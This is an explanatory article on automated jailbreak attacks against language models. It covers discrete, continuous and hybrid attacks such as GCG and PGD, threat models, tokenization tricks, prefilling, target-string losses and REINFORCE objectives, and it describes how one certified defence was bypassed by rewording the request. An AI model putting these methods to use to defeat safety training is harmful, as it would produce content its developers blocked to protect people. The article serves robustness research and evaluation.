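# Discrete, continuous and hybrid adversarial attacks on language models, in single-turn and multi-turn settings

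## How a prompt enters a language model and where an attack can change it

An adversarial attack on a language model is a search for an input that makes the model produce output its developers trained it not to produce. The target is usually a chat model that declines certain requests, and an input that gets it to comply anyway is called a *jailbreak*. People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, but researchers who measure robustness now rely on automatic attacks, in which a program changes the input, checks whether the change made compliance more likely, and keeps or discards it. The changes such a program can make depend on how text enters the model.

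### From text to probabilities

A program called the tokenizer splits a prompt into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. It might split the prompt "Name a fruit" into "Name", " a" and " fruit" (the spaces belong to the tokens), which could be entries 812, 57 and 3,301 of the vocabulary. All numbers in this example are invented. Real vocabularies are large; that of Falcon 7B, an open model from 2023, has about 65,000 entries, according to *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024).

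The number 3,301 is only a label, and entry 3,302 may have nothing to do with fruit. To do arithmetic on tokens, the model therefore represents each one as a *one-hot vector* $x$, which has one entry per token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the chosen token and 0 for all the others. The model's first layer holds a matrix $W$ with one column of real numbers per token. Multiplying $W$ by $x$ picks out the chosen token's column, $Wx$, which is called its *embedding*.

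From the embeddings until the output, the model works with continuous values. The network's layers turn the sequence of embeddings into a probability for each token in the vocabulary that it comes next. After "Name a fruit", the token "Apple" might get 0.30 and "Sure" 0.12. The software picks one token, appends it and runs the network again. The probability of a longer reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If a comma follows "Sure" with probability 0.8, the opening "Sure," has probability 0.12 × 0.8 = 0.096. Many attacks work by raising this product for an opening that signals compliance.

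### The chat template and safety training

Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains that a chat model still works by continuing a sequence of tokens. It appears to hold a conversation because a *chat template* turns a list of messages into one string. Each message has a role: "user", "assistant" for the model's own replies, or "system" for the operator's standing directions, which usually come first. The template inserts control tokens, which vary between models, to mark where messages begin and end. In an example from Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models*, one marker opens the user's message, "Hello, how are you?", and another closes it, while the assistant's replies have no such pair.

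When someone types "Name a fruit" into a chat window, the model receives a start marker, perhaps a system message, the marker for a user message, the three tokens of the prompt, and a closing marker. It then continues the text. The person typing controls only those three tokens.

Safety training changes how a model is likely to continue a prompt. A model trained only on a large body of text will continue more or less anything, so developers train it further. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the prevailing method, in which people compare replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning tunes the language model towards replies that score well. After a harmful request, the tokens that open a refusal become likely, while those that open a compliant answer become unlikely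 but remain possible. Other researchers had conjectured that if training weakens a behaviour without removing it, some prompt can still bring it back. Zou and colleagues regard their successful attacks as consistent with that conjecture.

### Five places to intervene

Most obviously, an attacker can change the text by rephrasing the request, placing it in a story or adding words after it. Any chat interface will accept the changed text.

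A program can also skip the text and choose the token sequence directly, by vocabulary number. This is almost the same as choosing text, except that some token sequences correspond to no text at all. For example, the tokens "sun" and "flower" together spell "sunflower", which the tokenizer may well encode as a single token, so that nobody can produce the original pair by typing. Beyer, Dornbusch and colleagues (2025), in *AdversariaLLM*, a paper on a toolbox for running attacks, checked 750,000 candidate prompts from 3,000 runs of a token-level attack and discarded 56.4 per cent as unreachable. An existing implementation discarded only 54.7 per cent, because it tested the attacker's tokens in isolation and missed merges with the neighbouring text. The difference affected 94 per cent of the runs. A researcher who skips the check may report successes that no user of a hosted model could reproduce.

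The third place is the one-hot vector, which doesn't have to contain a single 1 for the arithmetic to work. A program can put 0.7 on " fruit" and 0.3 on " flower", and the first layer will return the matching weighted average of the two embeddings. Replacing the choice of one token with a set of weights over the vocabulary is called a *relaxation*. The fourth place is the embeddings, where the attacker can write numbers directly without using the vocabulary. Both methods require the attacker to run a copy of the model, since public chat interfaces take text.

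Finally, an attacker can use earlier messages in a conversation to set up a later request. The template combines the whole conversation into one input for each new reply, including the model's own earlier replies.

### Why the gradient of a token is hard to follow

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input number, that shows how fast the loss (the quantity the attacker wants to make small) changes when that number changes slightly. For images, this is nearly all an attacker needs. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed every pixel of a photograph by 0.007 in the direction given by the sign of its slope. This changed the classification by GoogLeNet, a standard image network of the time, even though 0.007 is about the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record. Such small changes have a large combined effect because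 there are very many pixels and every change moves the loss in the same direction. The result is still a picture because brightness levels are ordered and closely spaced.

The same calculation works on a one-hot vector. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at some position, the slope for vocabulary entry $v$ is $w_v \cdot g$, where $w_v$ is that entry's column of $W$. One backward pass through the network therefore gives a slope for every token that could occupy that position. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ changes the entry for $a$ from 1 to 0 and the entry for $b$ from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in loss is the slope for $b$ minus the slope for $a$.

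Suppose an experimenter wants the reply to "Name a fruit" to begin with "Rose", and can change only the last token. The loss is the negative log probability of "Rose".

| Last token | Slope | Estimated loss after the swap | Loss when actually run |
|---|---|---|---|
| fruit (current) | 1.0 | – | 6.0 |
| flower | −2.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| planet | −2.5 | 2.5 | 7.1 |
| colour | 0.5 | 5.5 | 4.8 |

Following the gradient as one would for pixels, with a step of 0.1, gives 0.9 for "fruit", 0.2 for "flower", 0.25 for "planet" and −0.05 for "colour". No text corresponds to that vector. Rounding to the largest entry gives "fruit" again, so a program that rounds after every step will never reach another token. The program can instead swap in a new token directly, but a slope describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the current point, and a full swap lands far outside it. Here the estimate ranks "planet"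 first, while running the model shows that "planet" makes things worse and "flower" was the right choice. The slopes are still useful for drawing up a shortlist.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" for images with hardly perceptible changes that a network misclassifies, and found that other networks often misclassified the same images. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) applied gradients to discrete text, using the difference between two slopes to choose character swaps. Altering the last letter of "mood" changed a news story's classification from "World", at 57 per cent confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95 per cent. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the slopes to shortlist candidates, then ran the model on each one. It was designed to find out what a language model knows rather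 than to attack it. With odd-looking prompts from this search, RoBERTa reached 91 per cent accuracy in classifying the sentiment of film reviews, with no further training. In 2023 Zou and colleagues used a close variant, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), to attack safety-trained chat models. The main difference is that GCG considers swaps at all the attacker's positions in each step, while AutoPrompt fixes one position beforehand. On the open model Vicuna-7B, GCG produced the exact target text in 88 per cent of cases and AutoPrompt in 25 per cent.

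### Discrete, continuous and hybrid attacks

The families differ in what the program handles while it searches.

In a *discrete* attack, every candidate is plain text or a sequence of real tokens. Attacks typed by a person are discrete, and so is GCG, which computes gradients but only tries real tokens. *MIXAT* (2025), a paper on training models to resist attacks, divides discrete attacks into prompt-level attacks, which rephrase the whole request, and token-level attacks, which pick individual tokens.

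A *continuous* attack changes embeddings and need not correspond to any text. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) appends free vectors after the request and adjusts them all at once by gradient steps, with no limit on how far they move. *MIXAT* perturbs the embeddings of an existing prompt and keeps the perturbation within a fixed distance. The optimisation is easy, and Zou and colleagues call building such attacks "a relatively trivial process", but converting the result back to text is difficult. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) replaced an optimised embedding with its nearest real tokens and found that the attack consistently stopped working, because the rounding moved the input too far for the attack to work. This loss of effect on conversion to real tokens is called the *discretisation gap*.

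A *hybrid* attack optimises a continuous representation of tokens, then converts the result back into tokens. Geisler and colleagues assign each position non-negative weights that sum to one over the vocabulary. They use the gradient to update these weights, and take the token with the largest weight at each position to form a candidate. During the search, they also concentrate the weights on a few tokens so that less is lost in the conversion.

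The embeddings of the real tokens are separate points in a space of real vectors. A discrete attack can use only those points, a relaxation also allows weighted averages of them, and an unrestricted continuous attack can use any vector in the space. Having more vectors to choose from makes a low loss easier to find. The failure of a discrete attack is therefore weak evidence that a continuous one would fail, and the success of a continuous attack does not establish that any typed prompt would work.

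### One turn or several

A *turn* is one user message and the model's reply. A single-turn attack has to succeed with one message. A multi-turn attack pursues its goal over several messages in the same conversation, and later messages can depend on earlier replies. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, treats this dependence as the characteristic feature of multi-turn attacks.

What counts is the conversation with the target, however many attempts the attacker makes. PAIR is the awkward case. In PAIR a second language model drafts a prompt, looks at the target's response and drafts a better one, often many times over. But each draft goes to the target in a fresh conversation, so the target only ever deals with one message. Beyer and colleagues describe PAIR as "multi-turn refinement" and nevertheless list it as single-turn, which fits this definition. Their classification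 covers twelve attacks and a baseline:

| Setting | Family | Attack | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn | Discrete | ActorAttack | Builds prompts on ideas from actor-network theory |
| Multi-turn | Discrete | Crescendo | Escalates gradually, using the model's own replies |
| Single-turn | Discrete | AmpleGCG | Uses a specialised model to generate suffixes, which then transfer |
| Single-turn | Discrete | AutoDAN | Breeds prompts with a genetic algorithm |
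| Single-turn | Discrete | BEAST | Finds fluent suffixes by beam search |
| Single-turn | Discrete | Best-of-N | Tries very many small alterations |
| Single-turn | Discrete | Direct | Sends the plain request (the baseline) |
| Single-turn | Discrete | GCG | Swaps tokens with help from gradients |
| Single-turn | Discrete | HumanJailbreaks | Reuses prompts that people wrote |
| Single-turn | Discrete | PAIR | Has a second model refine the prompt |
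| Single-turn | Discrete | REINFORCE-GCG | Guides GCG by a judge's feedback |
| Single-turn | Continuous | PGD | Follows gradients in embedding space |
| Single-turn | Hybrid | PGD-Discrete | Relaxes tokens and repeatedly projects back |

Eleven of the table's thirteen rows are discrete attacks, including both multi-turn attacks. The definitions allow a continuous attack on a long conversation, but the toolbox did not contain one. The discrete attacks all use real text but have little else in common. GCG, for example, needs the model's weights, while Crescendo needs only a chat window. An attack's name also does not determine its family. PGD stands for projected gradient descent, a general optimisation method, and according to the toolbox's code page, LLM-QC's *AdversariaLLM*, it can run on embeddings and on relaxed one-hot vectors, with or without conversion to tokens.

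Other papers classify attacks differently. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak attacks and defences, sorts attacks into seven types by mechanism, with "multi-round" and "LLM-based" as separate types. *EvalSafetyGap* uses four overlapping axes. The word "hybrid" needs the most care because it can describe different combinations. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) applies it to attacks that combine random search with prompts transferred from elsewhere. Both components are discrete, so these attacks are discrete by the definitions above. *MIXAT* rephrases a request in real words and then perturbs the embeddings of the rephrased version. It does not convert the result back to tokens, so its final input is not text and the attack is continuous.

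## Deciding what the attacker is allowed to do

Someone who has downloaded an open model can run discrete, continuous and hybrid attacks on it, while a customer of a hosted chat service can only send messages and read the replies. Researchers therefore start from a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker wants, can see and can change. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre et al., 2023), it should state whether there is a system prompt and whether that prompt was written to stop this attack. It should also state whether the attacker may rewrite the whole prompt or only add to it, how many tokens they may add, and whether the reply must match a fixed string or any harmful reply counts. Small differences in these choices can change the measured robustness considerably, so figures from two papers are comparable only where the choices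 match.

### Four levels of access

Every attack sends input and reads output. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), which presents an open framework for running attack searches, lists what else each method needs. These requirements fit into four levels, each adding to the one before.

| Access to the target model | Who has it | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Text in, text out | Any user of a hosted service | Discrete attacks that work from the replies, such as PAIR, Crescendo and Best-of-N; prompts found on another model |
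| Token probabilities | Customers of some hosted models, for a few tokens at a time; holders of open weights, for all tokens | Discrete attacks that compute a loss but no gradient, such as random search, or BEAST if all probabilities are available |
| Gradients | Holders of open weights; the developer | Discrete attacks guided by gradients, such as GCG |
| Embeddings as input | Holders of open weights; the developer | Continuous attacks; hybrid attacks while they search |

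The usual shorthand is *black-box* for access to inputs and outputs only, and *white-box* for access to weights and gradients. The last two levels belong to the same people, since anyone who can compute gradients has the weights and can also skip the token lookup. The difference matters once the search is over. GCG and the hybrid attacks end with tokens, which the attacker can try on somebody else's hosted model. A continuous attack ends with vectors. Schwinn and colleagues point out that these can't move directly to another model, because each model has its own embedding space. (Whether an attacker with a private copy of the weights is a realistic threat is a separate dispute.)

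Fewer hosted models now offer the second level. An attack that tries to make the model likely to open its reply with a particular *target string* has to read that string's probability even while the model still refuses. An attacker who has the weights can place the target string in the reply and read each token's probability. A hosted service at best lists the likeliest tokens at each position of the reply that the model actually wrote, so the attacker can usually follow only the target's first token, and only if it makes the list. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* described a setting that returned between 1 and 20 such alternatives. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt found that the setting worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but not on the newer models, and a reply confirmed that the 3.X models no longer return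 these values. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says developers must drop the request for token probabilities unless they switch reasoning off, which GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide to calling Claude through OpenAI's software, lists the request as ignored and the matching response field as always empty. A success rate that depends on reading probabilities from an open model may therefore overstate what a customer of these services could achieve.

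The label "black-box" can hide how much access an attack needs. Ben-Tov and Sharif stress that an attack needs the access required by both its search method and its loss. They call one of their methods, RAL, which replaces GCG's gradient with random numbers, the strongest black-box optimiser in their comparison. But RAL takes token IDs as input, and every method in that comparison could read the full output probabilities, so a customer with only a chat window could not run it in that form.

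### What to limit in place of a small perturbation

In image research the attacker usually has to keep the perturbation $\delta$ small. A common rule is $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$, so no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. The attack on GoogLeNet used $\epsilon = 0.007$. The rule keeps the picture recognisable, so the right answer stays the same and a changed answer is an error. It also holds every attack to the same limit, so attacks can be compared.

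There is no accepted limit on how much an attacker may change a text. Changing one token turns "Do not boil the eggs" into "Do now boil the eggs", which reverses the instruction, while a complete rewording can leave the meaning intact, so the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much a message has changed. A researcher can limit how far an embedding moves, but that limit does not correspond to any rule about text. Someone writing a jailbreak also usually does not have to keep the prompt looking innocent, since that person is the user and may write anything. *AdversariaLLM* gives similar reasons, noting that the input consists of discrete tokens and that realistic threat models allow "near-unrestricted control" over it.

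Researchers limit other things instead, the simplest being length. Ben-Tov and Sharif give every method in their comparison a 20-token suffix. This makes the comparison fairer but doesn't restrict the attacker much, because a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens still allows $65{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{96}$, suffixes. A fluency limit is stricter because it rules out most strings of unrelated tokens. It requires the prompt to be about as predictable as ordinary text, judged by a language model or by how often its word pairs occur. A service could enforce this limit with a filter. Schwinn and colleagues cite early tests by Jain and colleagues in which filtering looked more promising for language models than it had for images.

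Besides restricting the prompt's length and fluency, a threat model can limit the queries and computation used to find it. With its original settings, GCG tries 512 candidates in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all. A customer of a hosted service would have to send and pay for that many messages without being detected. Someone with the weights would need computer time instead. Time is a poor measure of computation, though, because it depends on the program as well as the method. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests, two implementations of GCG with the same settings took about 60 and 149 minutes on the same type of graphics card. For their main comparison, they therefore limited the number of floating-point operations (*FLOPs*), which does not depend on hardware. Each run could use up to $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs, roughly as many as one original GCG run.

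### Token sequences that no text produces

An attacker who has the model's weights can give it any sequence of token IDs. A hosted service takes text instead, often only as a list of messages. *AdversariaLLM* notes that customers may be able to write the system message and the assistant's earlier replies as well as the user's, but they do not control how the service joins the messages. A search over token IDs can therefore end in an unreachable sequence, one that no text produces.

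*Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) describes byte-pair encoding, the usual method for building a tokenizer. The vocabulary starts with single characters. The algorithm then repeatedly adds the most frequent neighbouring pair of tokens in a body of text as a new token, until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. To split a new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order until no more apply, so every text has exactly one standard split. For example, Llama 3's tokenizer splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin". Its vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin", which spell the same word, but typing "penguin" never produces that split.

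A program can test a sequence $t$ by decoding it to text and encoding that text again. The sequence is reachable only if

$$\mathrm{enc}(\mathrm{dec}(t)) = t.$$

No other text can rescue a sequence that fails. If some text $s$ did encode to $t$, then decoding $t$ would give back $s$, and encoding it again would give $t$, so the test would have succeeded. (This assumes that the tokenizer preserves the text exactly.)

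The test has to cover the whole input, because tokens can merge where two pieces meet. As an example with an invented tokenizer, suppose the request is "Draw a book" and the search has chosen a three-token suffix.

| Sequence | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Request | "Draw", " a", " book" |
| Suffix | "case", " blue", " tree" |
| Input during the search | "Draw", " a", " book", "case", " blue", " tree" |
| Input when someone types the same text | "Draw", " a", " bookcase", " blue", " tree" |

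The suffix passes the test on its own, since "case blue tree" splits into the same three tokens. But appending it to "Draw a book" gives "Draw a bookcase blue tree", and the tokenizer merges " book" with "case". The model now receives five tokens instead of six, and the request is for a bookcase instead of a book. Typing a space before "case" doesn't help, because " case" is a different token. Tokens can also merge at the other end, where the suffix meets the chat template.

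Such merges explain why the two checks of 3,000 GCG runs described earlier gave different results. *AdversariaLLM* reports that its check, which encodes the whole conversation, catches 2 per cent more illegal sequences than the older check, which tests only the suffix. The more exact difference is 1.7 percentage points, or about 12,750 candidates, some four per run. In some cases, however, up to 15 per cent of the candidates that had passed the older check were unreachable.

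The paper also reports that its tokenisation corrections together raised the *attack success rate* (ASR) by up to 28 per cent on some models. ASR is the share of test requests for which a judge (a rule or a model that assesses the reply) counts the attack as successful. The paper does not specify whether the 28 per cent is relative or in percentage points. From a starting ASR of 50 per cent, a relative increase would give 64 per cent, while an increase in points would give 78 per cent. The supporting graph shows GCG against Llama-2-7B. The figure does not isolate the effect of the stricter test, because the corrections also include fixes to misplaced spaces and end-of-turn tokens. Rejecting more candidates could raise the success rate, probably because a search without the full test spends steps improving prompts that stop working once they are converted to text.

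Some attacks depend on unreachable token sequences, which the tokenizer never produces from text. Geh and colleagues keep the wording of a harmful request and change only how it is split into tokens. Their program starts from one split, tries all the slightly different ones, keeps whichever makes the target string most likely, and repeats. They scored replies from 0 to 1 for how fully they answered the harmful request. On Llama 3, with AdvBench requests, the average score rose from 0.023 with the standard split to 0.275, compared with 0.073 for GCG. On Gemma 2 it reached only 0.150, slightly below GCG's 0.170. The researchers suggest that pre-training is large enough for a model to learn what unusual splits mean, while the much smaller amount of safety training covers only the standard ones. Anyone running the model locally can use the attack, but a service that accepts only strings blocks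 it by making the standard split itself.

### Signs of a mistaken threat model

The most direct check is to write out the finished prompt as text, pass it through the ordinary chat template and compare the result with what the search recorded. Suppose an attack with the harmless target "Rose" has a loss of 0.4 when the model receives the stored token IDs and 5.2 when it receives the typed text (invented figures). The attack then works only for someone who can submit token IDs, and it should not count against a hosted model. The check requires a record of the exact input. *AdversariaLLM* stores every token, including those of the system message and the template, because some templates insert the current date, which changes the input from day to day.

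A threat model can also be too narrow, which makes a defence look stronger than it is. Schwinn and colleagues examined a defence by Kumar and colleagues that came with a mathematical guarantee. The defence cuts the prompt into all its substrings, uses a second model to classify each one as harmful or harmless, and refuses if any is harmful. Whatever suffix the attacker adds, the original request is still among the substrings, so the defence is at least as reliable as the second model's judgement of that request. But the guarantee holds only if the attacker keeps the original request in the prompt.

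Schwinn and colleagues first removed the request altogether, but this made the model difficult to attack. Next they replaced the request's revealing words with vague ones and left the specific content in the target string. In a harmless version, "Write a poem about roses" would become "Write a poem about things", and the attacker would search for a suffix that makes the reply begin "Here is a poem about roses". In the example they report, the model gave the harmful reply and the second model flagged neither the reworded request nor the suffix. They conclude that an evaluation should restrict the attacker as little as possible. This is sound advice for testing a defence, but estimating the risk to a hosted service requires tighter rules, because its customers cannot submit token numbers or embeddings.

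## Choosing what the attack optimises

A search program needs a number to rank its candidates. Ideally this would be the probability that the model gives a harmful reply, but there are far too many possible harmful replies to sum their probabilities. Most attacks that search over tokens instead use the *token-forcing loss*, which measures how unlikely the model is to begin its reply with a chosen target string.

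### The token-forcing loss

For an input $t$ and a target made of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the loss is

$$L(t) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(y_i \mid t, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

Suppose the request is "Name a fruit" and the target is the three tokens "Sure", "," and " here". A suffix that helps the attack might change the loss as follows, with natural logarithms and invented probabilities.

| Target token | Probability, no suffix | Loss | Probability, with suffix | Loss |
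|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.12 | 2.12 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| "," | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| " here" | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Whole target | 0.024 | 3.73 | 0.27 | 1.31 |

The program can read all three probabilities in one pass through the network, without generating a reply. To find a universal suffix, it averages the loss over several requests, as *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) does.

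Zou and colleagues chose a target that agrees to the request and repeats it, as in "Sure, here is a poem about roses". They decided against forcing a complete harmful answer because that would single out one of many acceptable answers and fit only one request. Forcing just the first token is too loose, because a suffix that tells the model to forget the request and tell a joke also makes "Sure" likely.

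Many implementations average the loss over the target's tokens, so the loss can be low even when the model is unlikely to start the target. If the first token, "Sure", has probability 0.05 and the other 19 tokens are nearly certain, the average loss is only 0.15, yet the model starts with "Sure" about once in twenty attempts. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) introduces a stricter loss, which adds a large constant for every target token after the point where the model's most likely reply departs from the target.

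### Why a compliant opening often brings compliance

A language model continues whatever text it has, including its own first words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of the reply, rather than teaching the model to stop after a bad start. They fed harmful answers to safety-trained models and their base models, and compared their next-token probabilities at each position. The difference was large at the start and small afterwards.

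Beginning a reply with a refusal makes a harmful answer much less likely, even in a model without safety training. The base model Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6 per cent of test requests, but to only 2.1 per cent when the researchers began its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they instead began a safety-trained model's reply with the first tokens of a harmful answer, a technique called *prefilling*, the attack's success rate rose from near zero to over 50 per cent as they supplied more tokens.

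Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. Human-written example refusals rarely begin with part of a harmful answer, and a model that has learned to refuse at once almost never produces such a beginning during reinforcement learning, so it is rarely penalised for continuing one. The problem persists in newer models. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found every model it tested vulnerable, with near-perfect success on most of them when the attacker could try all the study's prefills. But the vulnerability need not be permanent. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess the user's intent before answering, in which the effect of training is spread over the whole assessment.

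### When the model opens as asked and then fails to comply

In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) ran 800 GCG attacks with the usual target on four open models and labelled the replies by hand. Besides refusals, they found incomplete replies, some containing only the target sentence, and unfaithful replies, which went off topic or mocked the subject. In one unfaithful reply, the model took the verb "plant" literally and gave gardening advice.

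More than 80 per cent of attacks failed even at low loss. Refusals became rarer as the loss fell, but incomplete and unfaithful replies took their place. The researchers then prefilled the target, which amounts to a loss of zero. This removed the refusals, yet most replies were still incomplete or unfaithful.

Qi and colleagues reported 50 per cent, but the two teams prefilled different text. Qi's team used the beginnings of real harmful answers, which soon contain some substance, while Zhu's team used the usual target, which only repeats the request. Zhu and colleagues also applied a stricter standard, counting incomplete or mocking replies as failures.

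The usual target can also be hard to reach. Llama-3, for example, tends to begin its responses with "Here" and rarely with "Sure". Changing "Sure, here" to "Here" in the targets lowered GCG's loss and made it succeed more often on that model.

### Changing the loss

One response is to keep the target and measure progress towards it differently. A margin loss works with *logits*, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, the loss for target token $y$ can be written as

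$$\max\bigl(0,\; \max_{v \neq y} z_v - z_y + \kappa\bigr).$$

With a margin $\kappa$ of 5, the loss is 7 for a target token that scores 4 when its best rival scores 6, and zero for one that leads by 5 or more. The search can then concentrate on the target tokens that don't yet lead by that much. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) uses such a loss with relaxed tokens, on the grounds that a clear lead is more likely to survive the conversion back to real tokens.

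Other losses use the model's internal activations or attention weights. Researchers have found a direction in the activations that is associated with refusing, and an attack can penalise activations that point in that direction. An attack can also raise the attention weights from the last tokens of the chat template to the suffix. Attacks usually add these terms to the token-forcing loss, and both terms require access to the model's weights.

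*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) drops the target string and uses an objective based on entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's predictions are. The harmful replies this produced resembled the model's normal style, whereas the usual objective tended to produce word-for-word repetitions of the target. By the end of the search, though, the usual objective had produced the larger share of strongly harmful replies.

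### Fitting the target to the model

Zhu and colleagues kept the token-forcing loss but changed the target text. For each request, models without safety training propose openings for the response. The program prefills each opening in the target model, samples 25 continuations and has a judge count the complete, faithful answers. It then picks an opening that often leads to such answers and that the target model is already fairly likely to produce. With a 20-token suffix, GCG's results changed as follows (percentages of attacks).

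| Model | Target | Success | Refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Usual | 13.0 | 72.3 | 0.0 | 14.6 |
| | Adapted | 24.0 | 70.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | Usual | 12.8 | 45.6 | 22.1 | 19.5 |
| | Adapted | 54.6 | 23.7 | 4.1 | 17.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Usual | 16.8 | 48.3 | 16.8 | 18.1 |
| | Adapted | 45.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 | 33.0 |
| Gemma-2 9B | Usual | 11.2 | 4.0 | 17.0 | 67.8 |
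| | Adapted | 42.0 | 17.0 | 6.0 | 35.0 |

The same judge, a prompted Llama-3.1-70B, helped to choose the targets and scored the final replies, which could inflate the method's results. The researchers report that the relative gains also held under three other judges. A version that accepts any of four openings, by minimising $-\log \sum_k P(\text{opening}_k \mid t)$, reached 60 per cent on Llama-3.1 but was no better than a single opening on Llama-3.

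### Rewarding whole replies

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, return to the ideal objective and estimate it by sampling. The attack looks for the prompt $t$ with the highest expected score, $\mathbb{E}_{r \sim P(\cdot \mid t)}[R(r)]$, where $R(r)$ is a judge's score between 0 and 1 for the reply $r$.

Ordinary gradients can't follow this score back to the prompt, because sampling a reply involves choosing discrete tokens. REINFORCE, a method from 1992, uses the gradient of each sampled reply's log-probability instead and weights it by how well the reply scored. For $K$ replies, and up to a constant factor, the estimate is

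$$\nabla_t\, \mathbb{E}[R] \approx \sum_{i=1}^{K} \Bigl[ R(r_i) - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \neq i} R(r_j) \Bigr] \nabla_t \log P(r_i \mid t),$$

where $\nabla_t$ is the gradient with respect to the prompt's one-hot vectors. The bracket compares each reply with the average of the others. Suppose a judge scores three replies on whether they really are poems about roses, and gives 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. The weights are then 0.75, −0.45 and −0.30, so the search makes the first reply likelier and the other two less likely. If all three score 0, the weights vanish. The researchers therefore subtract a small extra constant, which pushes the search away from its current replies when all of them fail.

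Since $-\log P(r_i \mid t)$ is the token-forcing loss with $r_i$ as its target, the method amounts to forcing several targets at once, some with a negative sign, and replacing them as the search goes on. Early in an attack almost every sampled reply is a refusal, so Geisler and colleagues supplement random sampling and use up to four replies: the usual target, extended by the model; the model's most likely reply; one random reply; and a harmful reply from earlier in the search, if there is one. This biases the estimate but gives the search a target.

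They tested the objective in GCG and PGD (their hybrid attack on relaxed tokens), using all 200 standard requests from HarmBench, a common benchmark. HarmBench's judge, based on Llama 2 13B, scored the model's most likely reply, up to 512 tokens long. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

| Model | GCG, token forcing | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, token forcing | PGD, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57 | 88 | 56 | 82 |
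| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63 | 87 | 54 | 84 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56 | 17 | 22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35 | 73 | 57 | 69 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86 | 95 | 87 | 94 |

In the GCG runs, the same judge supplied both the rewards and the final scores, so some of the gain may come from exploiting that judge's mistakes. The PGD runs used rewards from a different judge, based on Mistral 7B, and still improved on every model, though only by five points on Llama 2.

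Most of the benefit seems to come from feeding the model's own replies back into the search. On Llama 3, adding a random reply to the usual target made almost no difference to GCG. Adding the earlier harmful reply raised the ASR from 34 to 56 per cent, and adding the most likely reply raised it to 73. The objective also matters more for choosing among candidates than for proposing them, since random token swaps ranked by REINFORCE beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin. With REINFORCE, a GCG step took 9.4 times as long on average.

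Adapting the target takes much less compute than REINFORCE and captures most of the gain on an undefended model. On Llama 3, the attack success rate was 70 per cent for token forcing with targets from *AdvPrefix*, 73 for REINFORCE with the usual target, and 81 for the two combined. The methods differ more against circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own harmful output. Token forcing succeeded 2 per cent of the time with the usual target and 14 with adapted ones, while REINFORCE reached 23 and 48. An evaluation that used only token forcing with the usual target would have made this defence look almost unbreakable.

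In *ECHO*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) also score whole replies, but without gradients or probabilities. Their program makes small word-level edits to the request, sends each version to the model and keeps those whose replies score highest. The scorer, HarmSig, is a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 29,744 replies from real attacks to reproduce the average score of three larger judges.

To isolate the scorer's effect, they ran the same search with four scorers on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 100 requests. StrongREJECT, in the middle column, is a judge that grades replies from 0 to 1.

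| Scorer during the search | Mean StrongREJECT score | HarmBench ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.062 | 1 |
| Share of the request's keywords in the reply | 0.099 | 2 |
| Probability of "Sure, here is" | 0.253 | 8 |
| HarmSig | 0.793 | 59 |

This comparison strongly supports scoring the reply in this kind of search. It is weaker evidence against token forcing in general, because it used a short target that doesn't repeat the request, and word-level edits may be a poor way to raise that target's probability.

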